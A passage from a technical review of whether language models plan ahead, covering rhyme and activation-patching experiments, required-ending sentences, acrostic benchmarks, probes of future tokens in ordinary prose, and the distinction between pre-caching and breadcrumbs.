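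The Claude experiment supports a more specific claim, that the lead-up depended on which word the model was going to write and not only on its sound. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", yet suppressing one of them changed the lead-up to suit the other. Neither word appears in the first line, so no head could have copied it from there. In an open model, Nainani and colleagues came closest to testing this when they suppressed the features for "habit" in Gemma 2 2B, but the words before the rhyme stayed the same. The other couplet experiments described here changed the rhyme from one sound to another, so they can't show whether the model chose a particular word or only a sound.

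A negative result at the line break also does not rule out planning, because Qwen-3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B might form a plan at the cue word, in layers after those that identify its sound. Replacing the hidden state there changes both the cue and any such plan. To separate them, researchers could keep the rhyme family the same and shift the middle-layer activations at the cue word from "light" towards "night". If the earlier words of the second line then changed to suit "night", that position would contain more than the sound of the cue.

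Position also affects whether steering works. In his earlier paper, Jacopin added vectors for 20 rhyme groups to Gemma 2 2B at the token just before the rhyme, and redirected fewer than 0.5% of the endings. Maar and colleagues used similar vectors at the cue word and succeeded in every model. A vector that describes first lines with a given rhyme may be meaningful at the end of a first line but nearly meaningless several words later. Jacopin had taken the failure as a sign that such methods can't detect planning, but he later limited that claim to the methods he had tested.

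Differences between the models remain after allowing for all this. Size alone can't explain them, because Gemma 3 27B used the line break and the larger Llama 3.1 70B barely used it. Gemma models also treat the comma at the end of the first line and the line break as two tokens, while the Qwen and Llama models combine them into one. But this can't be a sufficient explanation either, because Gemma 3 12B divides text in the same way as the 27B version and shows no effect. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause lies in the model's design or its training.

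## Sentences that must end with a given word

Researchers can also put the target word in the prompt, for example by asking for a sentence that ends in "apple". The model then doesn't have to choose the word, as it does when it needs a rhyme for a couplet. It only has to write text that leads to "apple" and end the sentence there.

The target word stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step, so the model doesn't need to hold it in a hidden state before it starts. The task therefore tests backward planning, or whether the early words of the sentence depend on how it has to end. A sentence can be much longer than a line of verse, so a clear result could show a longer lookahead distance than the couplets do. But unless the prompt fixes the sentence's length, the model has many ways to succeed without preparing.

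### The ideal next word

Suppose a model has written "At lunch, she" and the sentence has to end in "apple". Let P(w) be the probability the model would give to w as the next word if it had no instruction about the ending. Let E(w) be the probability that the sentence ends in "apple" if the model adds w and then continues in its ordinary way. Then

ideal probability of w = P(w) × E(w) / the sum of P(v) × E(v) over all possible next words v

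Here is an example with three possible next words and invented numbers:

| Next word | P | E | P × E | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ate | 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.01200 | 0.93 |
| met | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.03 |
| read | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.00050 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.01285, so about 1 in 78 ordinary sentences with this opening end in "apple". Choosing every word by the formula gives the same sentences, in the same proportions, as letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the sentences that end in "apple".

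Even after "ate", only 3% of ordinary sentences would end that way, but that is 30 times the chance after "met". Only the ratios between the chances affect the choice, so in the ideal case the ending already has a strong effect on the fourth word.

An improvising model would write "met" 35% of the time, regardless of E. It could still produce a correct answer, such as "At lunch, she met a friend who was eating an apple." The instruction only requires the sentence to end with "apple", and almost any unfinished English sentence can be completed that way. The formula is stricter because it favors openings that make "apple" a likely ending.

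A required first word is much easier to handle than a required last word. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives a required beginning as an example of a constraint that a standard language model can satisfy without distorting its other choices. The model starts with the given word and continues as usual, so E doesn't matter.

### "House", "apple" and a reversed line

In 2023, chatbots often failed even the easy version of this test. *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) reproduces five sentences each from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, which were asked to end every sentence with "house". All ten sentences contain the word, but only two of ChatGPT's and one of GPT-3.5's end with it. The paper treats this as a failure to follow instructions about word order.

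In five of the seven incorrect sentences, "house" is the subject, as in "The house was haunted", so the model had used the word near the start. The other two are "I built a house with my own two hands" and "We found a beautiful house to rent for the summer". Both would have been correct if they had ended at "house", and a model with no lookahead could have ended them there, so these two mistakes are poor evidence about planning.

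An informal version of the test asks a chatbot for ten sentences that end in "apple". In *Phi-3-128k chat about apples*, justinledwards (2024) tried it on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and added that the word "MUST be at the end". The first answer was "After a long day of work, I enjoy a refreshing glass of apple juice." A single chat is weak evidence, and the ten sentences are not independent trials, because a model that has written one correct sentence can reuse its pattern for the others.

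In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the harder task of writing a poem whose last line repeats the words of its first in reverse order. The hard part is writing a first line that makes sense in both directions, as "Dogs chase cats" does, since the last line then takes only careful copying. GPT-4 began with a line that made no sense backwards, which the researchers took as a sign that it could not plan ahead.

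*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) draws on their discussion and attributes such errors to models' inability to revise their text and lack of explicit training to plan far ahead. Neither rules out lookahead. A model that followed the formula above would also write one word at a time, but the ending would still influence its early words. The poem also requires a very unusual sentence and lookahead across the whole text, so GPT-4 could fail at it and still be able to prepare for a word ten tokens away.

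### Scores for required first and last words

The best-known measurements come from *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,080 writing tasks with constraints such as a fixed number of words or a required word in a given position. Its constraints come from real text in Wikipedia, news articles and old books, so every task has at least one natural solution. For example, a model gets the last word of each sentence in a real paragraph and must write a new paragraph whose sentences end with the same words.

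In July 2023, GPT-4 began sentences with a required word 100% of the time but ended them with one only 40 to 60% of the time. The other four models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, did much worse on endings.

The two tasks differ in more than the position of the required word. In the task on beginnings, all the sentences start with the same word, which can be as ordinary as "The". In the task on endings, each sentence has its own required word, and the paragraph fails if any sentence ends with the wrong one. If a model ended each sentence correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only 51% of three-sentence paragraphs right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). GPT-4 may therefore have been better at ending a single sentence correctly than its score suggests.

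*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sentence-ending task with 89 of the Wikipedia prompts. One requires three sentences that end in "convention", "president" and "Wisconsin".

| Model | Reasons before answering | Correct paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | no | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 33% |
| GPT-4o | no | 51% |
| o1 | yes | 83% |

GPT-4o scored in the same range as GPT-4 had a year earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored higher, but this doesn't count as evidence here because o1 reasons before answering, as many newer models do by default. All four models date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to current ability.

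*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) prints the answers of twelve versions of OLMo 3 and Tulu, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, to the prompt "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'". Nine of the twelve answers end in "apple", including all six from OLMo. The three failures come from the Tulu model with 8 billion parameters, at three stages of its training. One sentence per version is too few to measure accuracy, but the sentences help show how a model can meet the requirement.

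### Passing without preparing

The simplest way to end a sentence with a given word is to write freely and add a clause at the end that leads to it, as in "She closed the window, sat down and ate an apple." The first six words could begin many other sentences. Only "ate an", or perhaps "and ate an", needs to depend on the target, so the lookahead distance is two or three words.

A model can also keep extending the sentence until the required word fits. If the word is "apple", the model can write "She opened the bag that her brother had left on the table", which could end there, and then add "beside an apple". Here too, the required word affects only the last few words.

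Stock frames such as "The word on the card was apple" are harder to classify because they work with nearly any target. A model may start with "The word on the card" because a required word has to come last, so in one sense it has prepared from the beginning. But if it would write the same opening for "cello", the opening doesn't depend on the target word, and the lookahead distance as defined for the couplets is much shorter than the sentence. One of the OLMo models wrote a less generic example, "She finally picked her favorite fruit, the apple." The pattern would also suit "her favorite instrument, the cello", although "fruit" is specific to the target.

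The other OLMo sentences look better prepared, but naming "apple" in the prompt makes the model write about apples whether or not the word has to come last. Two versions began "For her afternoon snack, she decided to eat a crisp", and the target followed within two words. By the fourth word, "snack", a reader could guess that the sentence was about food. The smaller Tulu model's sentence, "She wanted an apple for lunch", also mentions food early, but it fails the test because "apple" isn't the last word.

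The sentences from Phi-3 and one version of OLMo show this problem especially clearly. Phi-3 began "After a long day of work, I enjoy" and failed by ending with "apple juice". OLMo began "After a long day, I enjoyed" and passed by ending with "a crisp, juicy apple". The openings are nearly the same, so the opening of the correct sentence need not depend on where "apple" appears. The required ending may have affected only the last few words.

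### Fixing the length

An exact word count makes it harder to add a spare clause. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023), Sun, Tian and colleagues gave models the start of a sentence from a romance novel or a short story and asked them to complete it in a set number of words, ending on a given word. In their example, the start is "This is a story about a young girl's", the last word is "town", and a correct five-word completion is "redemption in a small town". The test covered every length from 2 to 10 words, with 100 sentences for each.

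| Model | Right last word | Right length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74% | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-2 Large, trained on the task | 86% | 64% | 60% |

Only about half of the ChatGPT completions with the right last word also had the right length. The failures that the researchers checked were all too short, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have succeeded mainly by adding words until the target fitted. Its success rate fell suddenly, from above 60% to about 40%, when the required length rose from five words to six.

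GPT-2 Large did better, although it is an older and much smaller model. Training on the task evidently matters a great deal, so ChatGPT's low score may reflect a lack of such training more than a limit on how far ahead a model can plan.

A model may fail under this control simply because it miscounts words. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) tested GPT-4 without specifying the last word. GPT-4 included every required keyword in 97% of its sentences but wrote the exact number of words requested only 51% of the time. Its average error was 0.6 words, so researchers could allow a difference of one word and still exclude most added clauses.

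Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how a model keeps count in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the required length was ten words or fewer, nearly all the sentences had exactly that length. At 24 words, the median error was still below four words.

To find out where the model uses the length, they took pairs of prompts with the same target word but different lengths, say 10 and 14 words. They kept only the pairs where the model began both sentences with the same nine words. They stopped the longer sentence after those nine words and replaced the hidden state at "-word" in its prompt, as in "14-word", with the one from the shorter prompt. The score of "telescope" as the next word rose sharply, but only when they replaced the state between about layers 4 and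 18.

At layer 18, three attention heads read the length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, another from the middle on, and the third at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly as the end approaches, so the researchers call them countdown heads.

The count could help a model prepare a suitable closing phrase, because the signal starts to grow before the last word is due. But the experiment doesn't show that the model chose the first nine words to lead to "telescope". The researchers picked openings that the model had used for both lengths, and varied only the position where the word should appear. A model could write such an opening with little thought for the ending, then start preparing for "telescope" when the count is low.

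Very short sentences would test this better than long ones. A five-word sentence that ends in "telescope" has only four other words, which leaves little room for an unrelated clause. But a short sentence can demonstrate lookahead over only a few words.

### Unusual words and natural sentences

"Apple" is an easy target because a sentence can end with a concrete noun in many ways. "From" is harder. "She never forgot the village she came from" needs a place and a clause about coming from it, so the writer has to set up the ending at least a few words earlier. But a sentence can also end with "from" by merely mentioning the word, as in "The last word is from". Researchers would therefore need to exclude such sentences and check that the rest sound natural.

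Grand and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of every paragraph from 1 to 10. On the task with required endings, GPT-4o averaged 8.2 and o1 only 6.7, although o1 was correct far more often. o1 may sometimes have forced the required words into awkward sentences. But the averages include paragraphs that failed the task, and a model that ignores the constraint can still write very coherent text. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, averaged 7.7 without getting any paragraph right. To judge how well models prepare for an ending, researchers should rate only the successes, without telling the judge which word the prompt required.

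Naturalness isn't sufficient either. "She closed the window, sat down and ate an apple" is a natural sentence, but its first half has no connection to the last word.

### Measuring how early the ending matters

The most direct measure is how early in the sentence the target becomes more likely than it would otherwise be. Researchers could adapt the regeneration test to measure this by removing the instruction and resampling the rest of the sentence after each word. The share of completions that end in "apple" estimates E for each opening.

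In the invented example, the probability of ending in "apple" is 0.01285 after "At lunch, she" and 0.030 after "At lunch, she ate". The contribution of "ate" in bits is

log₂(0.030 / 0.01285) = 1.2

"Met" contributes −3.7 bits because it makes the ending less likely. In any sentence with this opening that ends in "apple", the contributions of the remaining words, including "apple" and the period, add up to log₂(1 / 0.01285), or 6.3 bits. In a well-prepared sentence, these bits are spread over its length. After "met", the remaining words must contribute 10 bits, and if the model adds a clause at the end just to reach "apple", nearly all of those bits come from the last few words.

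This quantity is a form of conditional pointwise mutual information, which *Back to the Future* (2025) uses to study how people plan sentences. It measures how much a word and the text after it reveal about each other, given the text before. *Back to the Future* notes that the measure is symmetric, so a high value could mean either that the speaker had already planned the later text and chose the word to suit it, or that the speaker chose a word that would make later text easier to produce. For a language model, a high value could also mean that the prompt made both the word and the ending more likely.

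Sentences from a prompt that asks for "apple" anywhere in the sentence would be a better baseline than sentences written without any instruction, because merely mentioning "apple" changes what a model writes about. If openings written for a required ending led to a final "apple" more often than openings from this baseline, the required position would have to be the cause. None of the benchmarks described here includes that comparison.

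Such a difference would meet Maar and colleagues' criterion for successful backward planning. Researchers could test the cause by patching "apple" in the prompt with "cello" and seeing how early the sentence changes. They would need the same control for subject matter, because the patch would also change what the sentence is about.

### Forcing the ending from outside

A program can also make a model satisfy a constraint. At each step, it removes the tokens that would break the rule and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For a required last word, it could let the model end the sentence only right after "apple".

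*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* discusses using this method to enforce a rule that bans a single word. The output always obeys the rule, but the probabilities of the different texts are not those of the ideal distribution. The same happens with a required ending, because the program does nothing until the model is about to end the sentence. After "At lunch, she", the model would still write "met" 35% of the time instead of the ideal 3%.

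A search over several sentences can come closer to the ideal. In Grand and colleagues' system, GPT-4o writes a task-specific program that controls Llama 3.2 1B. The program has Llama write several candidate texts in parallel and inserts the required words at their set positions. Each time it inserts a word, it multiplies the candidate's score by the probability Llama gave that word. In one example, the fourth word had to be "Glasgow". Llama gave "Glasgow" a very low probability after "The year begins", so the program dropped that candidate and continued with better ones, such as "The students at Glasgow".

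On the paragraphs with required endings, this raised Llama's success rate from 0% to 20%. The rate reached 56% when GPT-4o was given a program the researchers had written for the same task. Average coherence was about 4 out of 10 in both cases, compared with 7.7 for Llama's own incorrect paragraphs.

These success rates don't show whether Llama itself looks ahead, because the program would keep the openings that happened to suit the ending even if Llama wrote them all without regard to it. The program uses the probability of the inserted word to estimate how well a finished opening suits the ending. A model with lookahead would have to take this into account before writing the opening.

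## Acrostics and other letter patterns

An acrostic is a text in which certain letters, usually the first letter of each line, spell a word. In the most familiar version, someone else supplies the word. *Acrostic Poem Generation* (2020), an early attempt to have a neural network write such poems in English, also required the content to suit the word and the lines to rhyme. A model needs almost no lookahead to write an acrostic on a supplied word, though the result can look carefully planned because the word determines how every line begins.

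### When the prompt supplies the word

LitCharts, a website of guides to literature, illustrates the form with a short poem that spells ROSE.

| Lines already finished | Letter needed | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | "Roses are red," |
| 1 | O | "Oranges yummy," |
| 2 | S | "Sugar's a sweet," |
| 3 | E | "Elixir in my tummy." |

Suppose a model has finished the first line of this poem. ROSE is in the prompt, so the model can attend to it. The next line must start with a word that begins with O, such as "Oranges", "Over" or "Once". The model doesn't have to choose that word while it is still writing the first line, so the lookahead distance is zero.

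The formula for the ideal next word, from the sentences with a required ending, gives the same result. There, E(w) was the chance of meeting the requirement after writing w. Almost any first line leaves the model equally free to start the second with O, so E is about the same for every candidate word and cancels out:

P(w) × E / the sum of P(v) × E over all words v = P(w)

The ideal model would therefore write the rest of the first line just as it would without the acrostic.

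One small exception is the third line of the rose poem, which runs on into the fourth, so the next word after "a sweet" has to be a noun that begins with E. The model may have written "sweet" to lead to "elixir", or it may have chosen "elixir" only after writing "sweet". Rare letters would make a better test. In an acrostic of FOX, the last line has to begin with a word like "Xylophones" or "X-rays", and few lines lead naturally to either. If the O line mentioned music or hospitals more often in acrostics of FOX than in acrostics of FOG, the coming X would be the likely cause.

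### Near-perfect scores and total failure

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of instruction, giving between one and twelve at a time. One instruction asked for sentences whose first letters spell a given word, such as DREAM. The models succeeded 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 50% of the time on average across all instruction counts.

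An acrostic requires no more lookahead when the prompt also bans a word or asks for a table, so the drop must have other causes. One is writing the wrong number of sentences. A model that writes six sentences for DREAM fails even if the first five start with the right letters. Acrostic failures and failures to write an exact number of sentences tended to occur together, and the link was one of the strongest among 601 pairs of instructions.

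*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a much longer pattern, a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The request was part of a conversation with several turns and sometimes came with other format rules. Twelve Claude and open-weight models failed in all of their 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31.

The alphabet is even more predictable than a supplied word, so these failures are very weak evidence about lookahead. Length alone could explain many of them. If a model got each sentence right 80% of the time, independently, it would get all 26 right only about once in 330 attempts (0.8 to the power of 26).

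Neither study tested only writing without reasoning. Vasileva's prompts didn't ask for reasoning, but Claude 4.7 Opus used extended reasoning and some other models wrote reasoning into their answers. Xu and colleagues left reasoning on for the Claude and Gemini models but turned it off for eight of the nine open-weight models. Those eight all failed, and they provide the best evidence about writing without reasoning.

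### Spelling and lost count

A model receives "Elixir" as one or more tokens, not as separate letters. To use the word in an acrostic, it must have learned that the first token begins with E. Yao and colleagues note that tasks such as writing a sentence of exactly 82 characters are hard for token-based models for a similar reason. Vasileva's 99% result suggests that current models know the first letters of common words well enough to write a short acrostic.

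Other letters may be harder. A ban on one letter, for example, depends on the spelling of every word in the text. Vasileva's models obeyed such a ban only 47% of the time when it was the only instruction. But a model that overlooked the banned letter in fewer than one word in a hundred would score about the same on texts of 100 words, so the figure doesn't imply that the models spell badly. Some failures were refusals, in which the model used the letter while explaining that it couldn't avoid it.

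The pattern of errors can help distinguish the causes. A model that has lost its place in ROSE might repeat a letter and begin its lines with R, O, O and S. A model that has misjudged how a word is spelled would get one letter wrong and the rest right. If it went by sound, it might use "Knowing" for N or "Hour" for O.

Researchers could also remove the need to count by printing the required letter at the start of each line, so that the model only has to complete the word. Asking the model separately for the first letters of the words it used would test its spelling. Any errors that remained after both controls might still have a cause other than poor lookahead, such as an overlooked instruction.

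### Letters at the end of a line

Vasileva's test includes a harder version, the terminal acrostic. The model must write five sentences so that the first letters of their last words spell a word such as BRAVE or STORM.

| Instruction, given alone | Success |
|---|---|
| First words' initials spell a given word | 99% |
| Last words' initials spell a given word | 39% |
| Each sentence begins with the last word of the one before | 86% |

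The tasks in the first two rows both require the model to know initials, track its place in the word and write the right number of sentences, so none of these skills should account for most of the difference between the rows. The third row shows that models can usually follow a rule about last words when they can end a sentence with almost any word. The hard part seems to be ending a sentence with a word that both fits and has the right initial.

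Lookahead would help with that, but a model could also manage without it by extending the sentence until a word with the right initial came up and then stopping, much as it can with a required last word. The low score therefore shows that many models do neither reliably. Some may write ordinary acrostics instead, because those are far more common and so more familiar. Scores also varied widely around the average. A model that got each sentence right 83% of the time would score 39%, but Grok 4.1 scored close to zero.

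A telestich, as LitCharts defines it, uses the last letter of each line. These four lines spell ROSE at their ends:

- They walked along the river
- and hummed a slow tango
- beneath a thousand stars
- until the light was gone

When a pattern fixes the last letter of a line, the model needs information about how words end as well as how they begin. The lookahead can still be very short. After "and hummed a slow", a model can choose a noun that ends in O, such as "tango" or "solo". Many lines that need an S can end with a plural. Preparing earlier helps much only when few words end in the required letter, as with V or U.

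A double acrostic spells a word with the first letters of its lines and a word with the last letters. If both words were ROSE, the first line would have to begin and end with R, as "Rain fell along the river" does. The two requirements hardly affect each other. The model meets the first as soon as it writes "Rain", and a line that begins with "Rain" can end in almost any letter, so the main difficulty is still ending the line with the right letter.

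The two ends do affect each other when there is little text between them. In one task from Yao and colleagues, the model must write a single ten-letter word whose first letter is S, third is R and ninth is E. "Strengthen" and "straighten" both work. A model that writes the word in several tokens and starts with "str" could finish either one, but it could also write the six-letter "strong". Choosing the whole word first would avoid that mistake. The model would be looking ahead a few tokens at most, and not at all if the word were a single token. A wrong answer could also come from miscounting the letters.

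### A word the model chooses itself

Suppose instead that a user prompts the model to choose a word without naming it, then write a four-line poem in which the first letters of the lines spell that word. If the model settles on SONG at the start, that choice influences the first word of the first line, but the spelling is complete only with the first word of the fourth. With eight tokens per line, the lookahead distance would be 24 tokens, several times longer than in the couplets. No published study seems to have tested models on this version under controlled conditions.

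An acrostic that spells a word would not be enough to show that the model had chosen the word in advance. The model could start one line with "Summer" and the next with "Over", and only then choose one of the many words that begin with SO, such as SONG, SOUL or SOIL. To avoid a sequence of letters that no word begins with, it only needs to have learned roughly which letters often follow each other.

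Resampling can provide better evidence. Researchers would stop the poem after two lines, sample several hundred continuations and record which word each one spells. They would compare the results with other poems that the same model wrote from the same prompt and that also begin with S and O. These show what the first two letters alone would predict. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word | After these two lines, p | After other openings with S and O, q |
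|---|---|---|
| SONG | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| SOUL | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| SOIL | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The original ending is one random draw from p. The chance that a new continuation spells the same word is

the sum of p(w) × p(w) = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66

If only the letters mattered, new continuations would follow q, and the chance would be

the sum of p(w) × q(w) = 0.24 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.31

Averaged over many poems, the first number exceeds the second only if the text of the opening affects the word beyond its two initials.

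Such an excess could mean that the model chose SONG early and wrote lines to suit it, or that it happened to write about a choir and SONG then became the obvious word. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could collect poems on the same subjects that the model wrote with no acrostic in the prompt, and keep those whose first two lines happen to begin with S and O. They could then add the acrostic instruction and let the model continue from those two lines. If these openings narrowed down the word as much as openings written for an acrostic, the subject would explain the result. If they narrowed it down less, the later word had probably influenced the acrostic openings, which Maar and colleagues would call behavioral evidence of backward planning.

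If the two numbers are equal and low, the model probably had not settled on a word by the end of the second line, since every continuation starts from the same hidden states. If they are equal and high, for example because the model spells SONG after nearly every opening with S and O, it may have chosen SONG before the first line each time, or it may just complete SO that way. Researchers would then have to check whether the first line began with S much more often than the first lines of ordinary poems by the same model. If it did, the acrostic must already have affected the line's first word.

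In the closest published experiment, described in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, researchers stop a game of Hangman partway and make several copies of the conversation. In one copy they ask the model to reveal its secret word, and in each of the others they ask whether the secret is a particular word that fits the clues. A model passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size.

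The same work proves that a model with access only to the public text can't guarantee both that several words remain possible and that its answers always fit one word chosen in advance. For the acrostic, this rules out a secret stored separately from the text, but the first two lines could still commit the model to a word.

Hangman is also a harder test in some ways, because the model has to answer direct questions about its word, which may require a different ability from continuing a poem. The researchers counted a game as a failure if the secret word had already appeared in the conversation. The acrostic test would need a similar rule to exclude poems with "song" in the title or the first two lines.

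## Ordinary prose as the comparison case

All the tests so far use text in which a later word has to meet some requirement. To interpret them, researchers need to know how well a probe can predict later words from a model's hidden states in ordinary prose, where nothing requires a particular word. If a probe could predict the eighth token ahead in a news article as well as it predicts a rhyme, its success with couplets would not be evidence that the model prepares for rhymes.

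### Reading later tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure this and applies it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". The hidden state at "in" must contain enough information to predict "New", and the researchers asked whether it also contains information about "York".

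They first trained linear maps to predict the later token from that one hidden state. They also copied the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model then wrote "New York". An arbitrary prompt may not reveal everything the state contains, so in a third version they copied the state into a prompt of ten artificial tokens, which they had trained to make this method work as well as possible.

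For the token after next, the trained prompt matched GPT-J's own output more than 48% of the time. A baseline that used only the frequencies of adjacent tokens scored 20.1%. The linear maps scored about 25% at the layer where the trained prompt did best, in the middle of the model.

The 48% depends on more than the hidden state. In the transplant tests, the researchers added the tokens in between to the prompt, so "New" was already in the text when the model had to produce "York". The linear maps didn't have those tokens, and they beat the baseline by only a few points. The test also covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the less predictable text. Accuracy ranged from 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%.

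Long names such as "New York City" don't explain the result, because accuracy on names was no better than on other text. It was 44% for the token after next, then 42% and 37% for the two tokens after that, which were the furthest ahead tested.

"York" may also be readable at "in" simply because the model has to identify the city before it can write "New". So the method can detect that the model expects a later word, but it doesn't test whether that word has influenced the words before it.

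### Eight tokens ahead

Ma and Rui looked further ahead to check that their couplet results were not typical of all text. They had three models continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, and trained linear probes to predict the token a fixed number of positions later. They used 1,000 passages for training and 200 for testing, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was in the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better at any layer than guessing by word frequency.

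In the couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted the eighth token in prose. Part of this advantage comes from the task, because a rhyming word always ends its line and the first line rules out most of the vocabulary. In prose, the eighth token may be a comma or a piece of a word, and one extra adjective shifts every token after it. A model might encode that "Paris" is likely to appear soon without encoding whether it will be the seventh token or the ninth, and this test would score that as a failure. The control is good evidence that models don't encode a detailed forecast of the next eight tokens in a form that a linear probe can read, but it doesn't rule out less specific information about what is coming.

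How far ahead a model's computation reaches also seems to depend on the kind of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much information their computation on the prompt shares with each later token. For strings that follow a simple grammar, the shared information was highest for the first few tokens and then fell. For paths through a network of points, it stayed comparatively high. In Ma and Rui's control, prose showed the same pattern as the grammar strings.

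### Computed for later, or useful now

Even when a hidden state does contain information about later tokens, the model may not have computed it for their sake. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help with later ones.
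- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

A representation of New York after "Madison Square Garden is located in" could easily be a case of breadcrumbs, since it helps to predict both "New" and "York". A representation of Austin at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a better candidate for pre-caching, because it does little to help predict the next word, "is".

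To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how a model learns. Training reduces the model's loss, which is high when it gives the correct token a low probability. Later positions read earlier hidden states through attention, so an error on a later token normally also adjusts the computation at earlier positions:

ordinary training adjusts position i to reduce loss(i) + loss(i + 1) + … + loss(n)

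myopic training adjusts position i to reduce loss(i) only

Under myopic training, later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to reduce errors at later positions. The model can then use breadcrumbs but isn't trained to pre-cache. The difference in loss between ordinary and myopic training, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

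The researchers first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to repeat x if the switch is off, or add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it for later, even though the sine isn't useful at that position.

Models with ordinary training learned to do this. Their normalized loss was below 0.1 in every version of the task, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. In one version, the switch was on only 1% of the time, and the model still computed and stored the sines even though about 90% of them (0.99 to the power of 10) were never needed.

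On ordinary text, pre-caching made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. About 94% of the benefit of context was therefore available without pre-caching. The researchers also trained a model solely for next-token prediction while giving it access to the ordinary model's earlier hidden states. This second model's loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

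They then tried larger models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. But they started with already trained models and trained them further, in the ordinary or the myopic way, on passages of 64 tokens. The gap may have grown because larger models relied more on pre-caching, or because they needed longer to adjust to the new training.

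Pre-caching and planning can each occur without the other. Before "an accountant", a representation of the noun helps the model predict "an", the very next token. A myopic model could learn to use that representation, though Hanna and Ameisen count it as planning. A model that stores a sentence's subject to help predict a later verb is pre-caching, but it hasn't chosen any later word. The pre-caching results are most relevant to planning over longer distances. For example, a "rabbit" feature at a line break would have to be pre-cached if the first words of the next line don't depend on it.

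### A third source of information about later tokens

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out that a model uses the same parameters at every position. If a computation helps at one position, the model may also perform it at positions where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. Wu and colleagues' earlier comparison doesn't isolate this explanation.

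They traced how each of the three sources contributed to a feature during training. One test used a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet the model represents them to some extent. Pre-caching contributed to these features, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on the researchers' scale, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91.

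Rofin and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma 2. Features learned to help predict later tokens contributed less to the model's lookahead than features learned to predict the next token, which the researchers regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The features with the highest and lowest influence on later tokens tended to concern code and similar formal material. The results from this more recent model support Wu and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary text, but they don't show how much pre-caching the largest current models do.

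### Can the whole response be read from the prompt?

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make a much stronger claim than the eight-token control would suggest. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a math problem
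- the animal that appears in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, given after an explanation
- whether the model's answer to a hard question will be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement will match the facts.

The probes beat chance on the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt.

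The two results are compatible because a rough property of a whole response is much easier to predict than the exact token eight positions ahead. But many of these properties follow from the prompt. A math problem with many parts needs a solution with many steps, whether or not the model has planned one. A program that read only the prompt could predict the number of steps better than chance, so chance is a weak baseline. In the multiple-choice task, the model explains its reasoning before it answers, so it could work out the answer while writing the explanation.

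Dong and colleagues used greedy sampling, so a good enough probe could predict the animal even if the model improvised every word. They acknowledge that random sampling might give different results, and suggest training probes to predict the probability of each outcome. Those probabilities would describe an expectation better, but they still wouldn't show that the model had settled on one animal.

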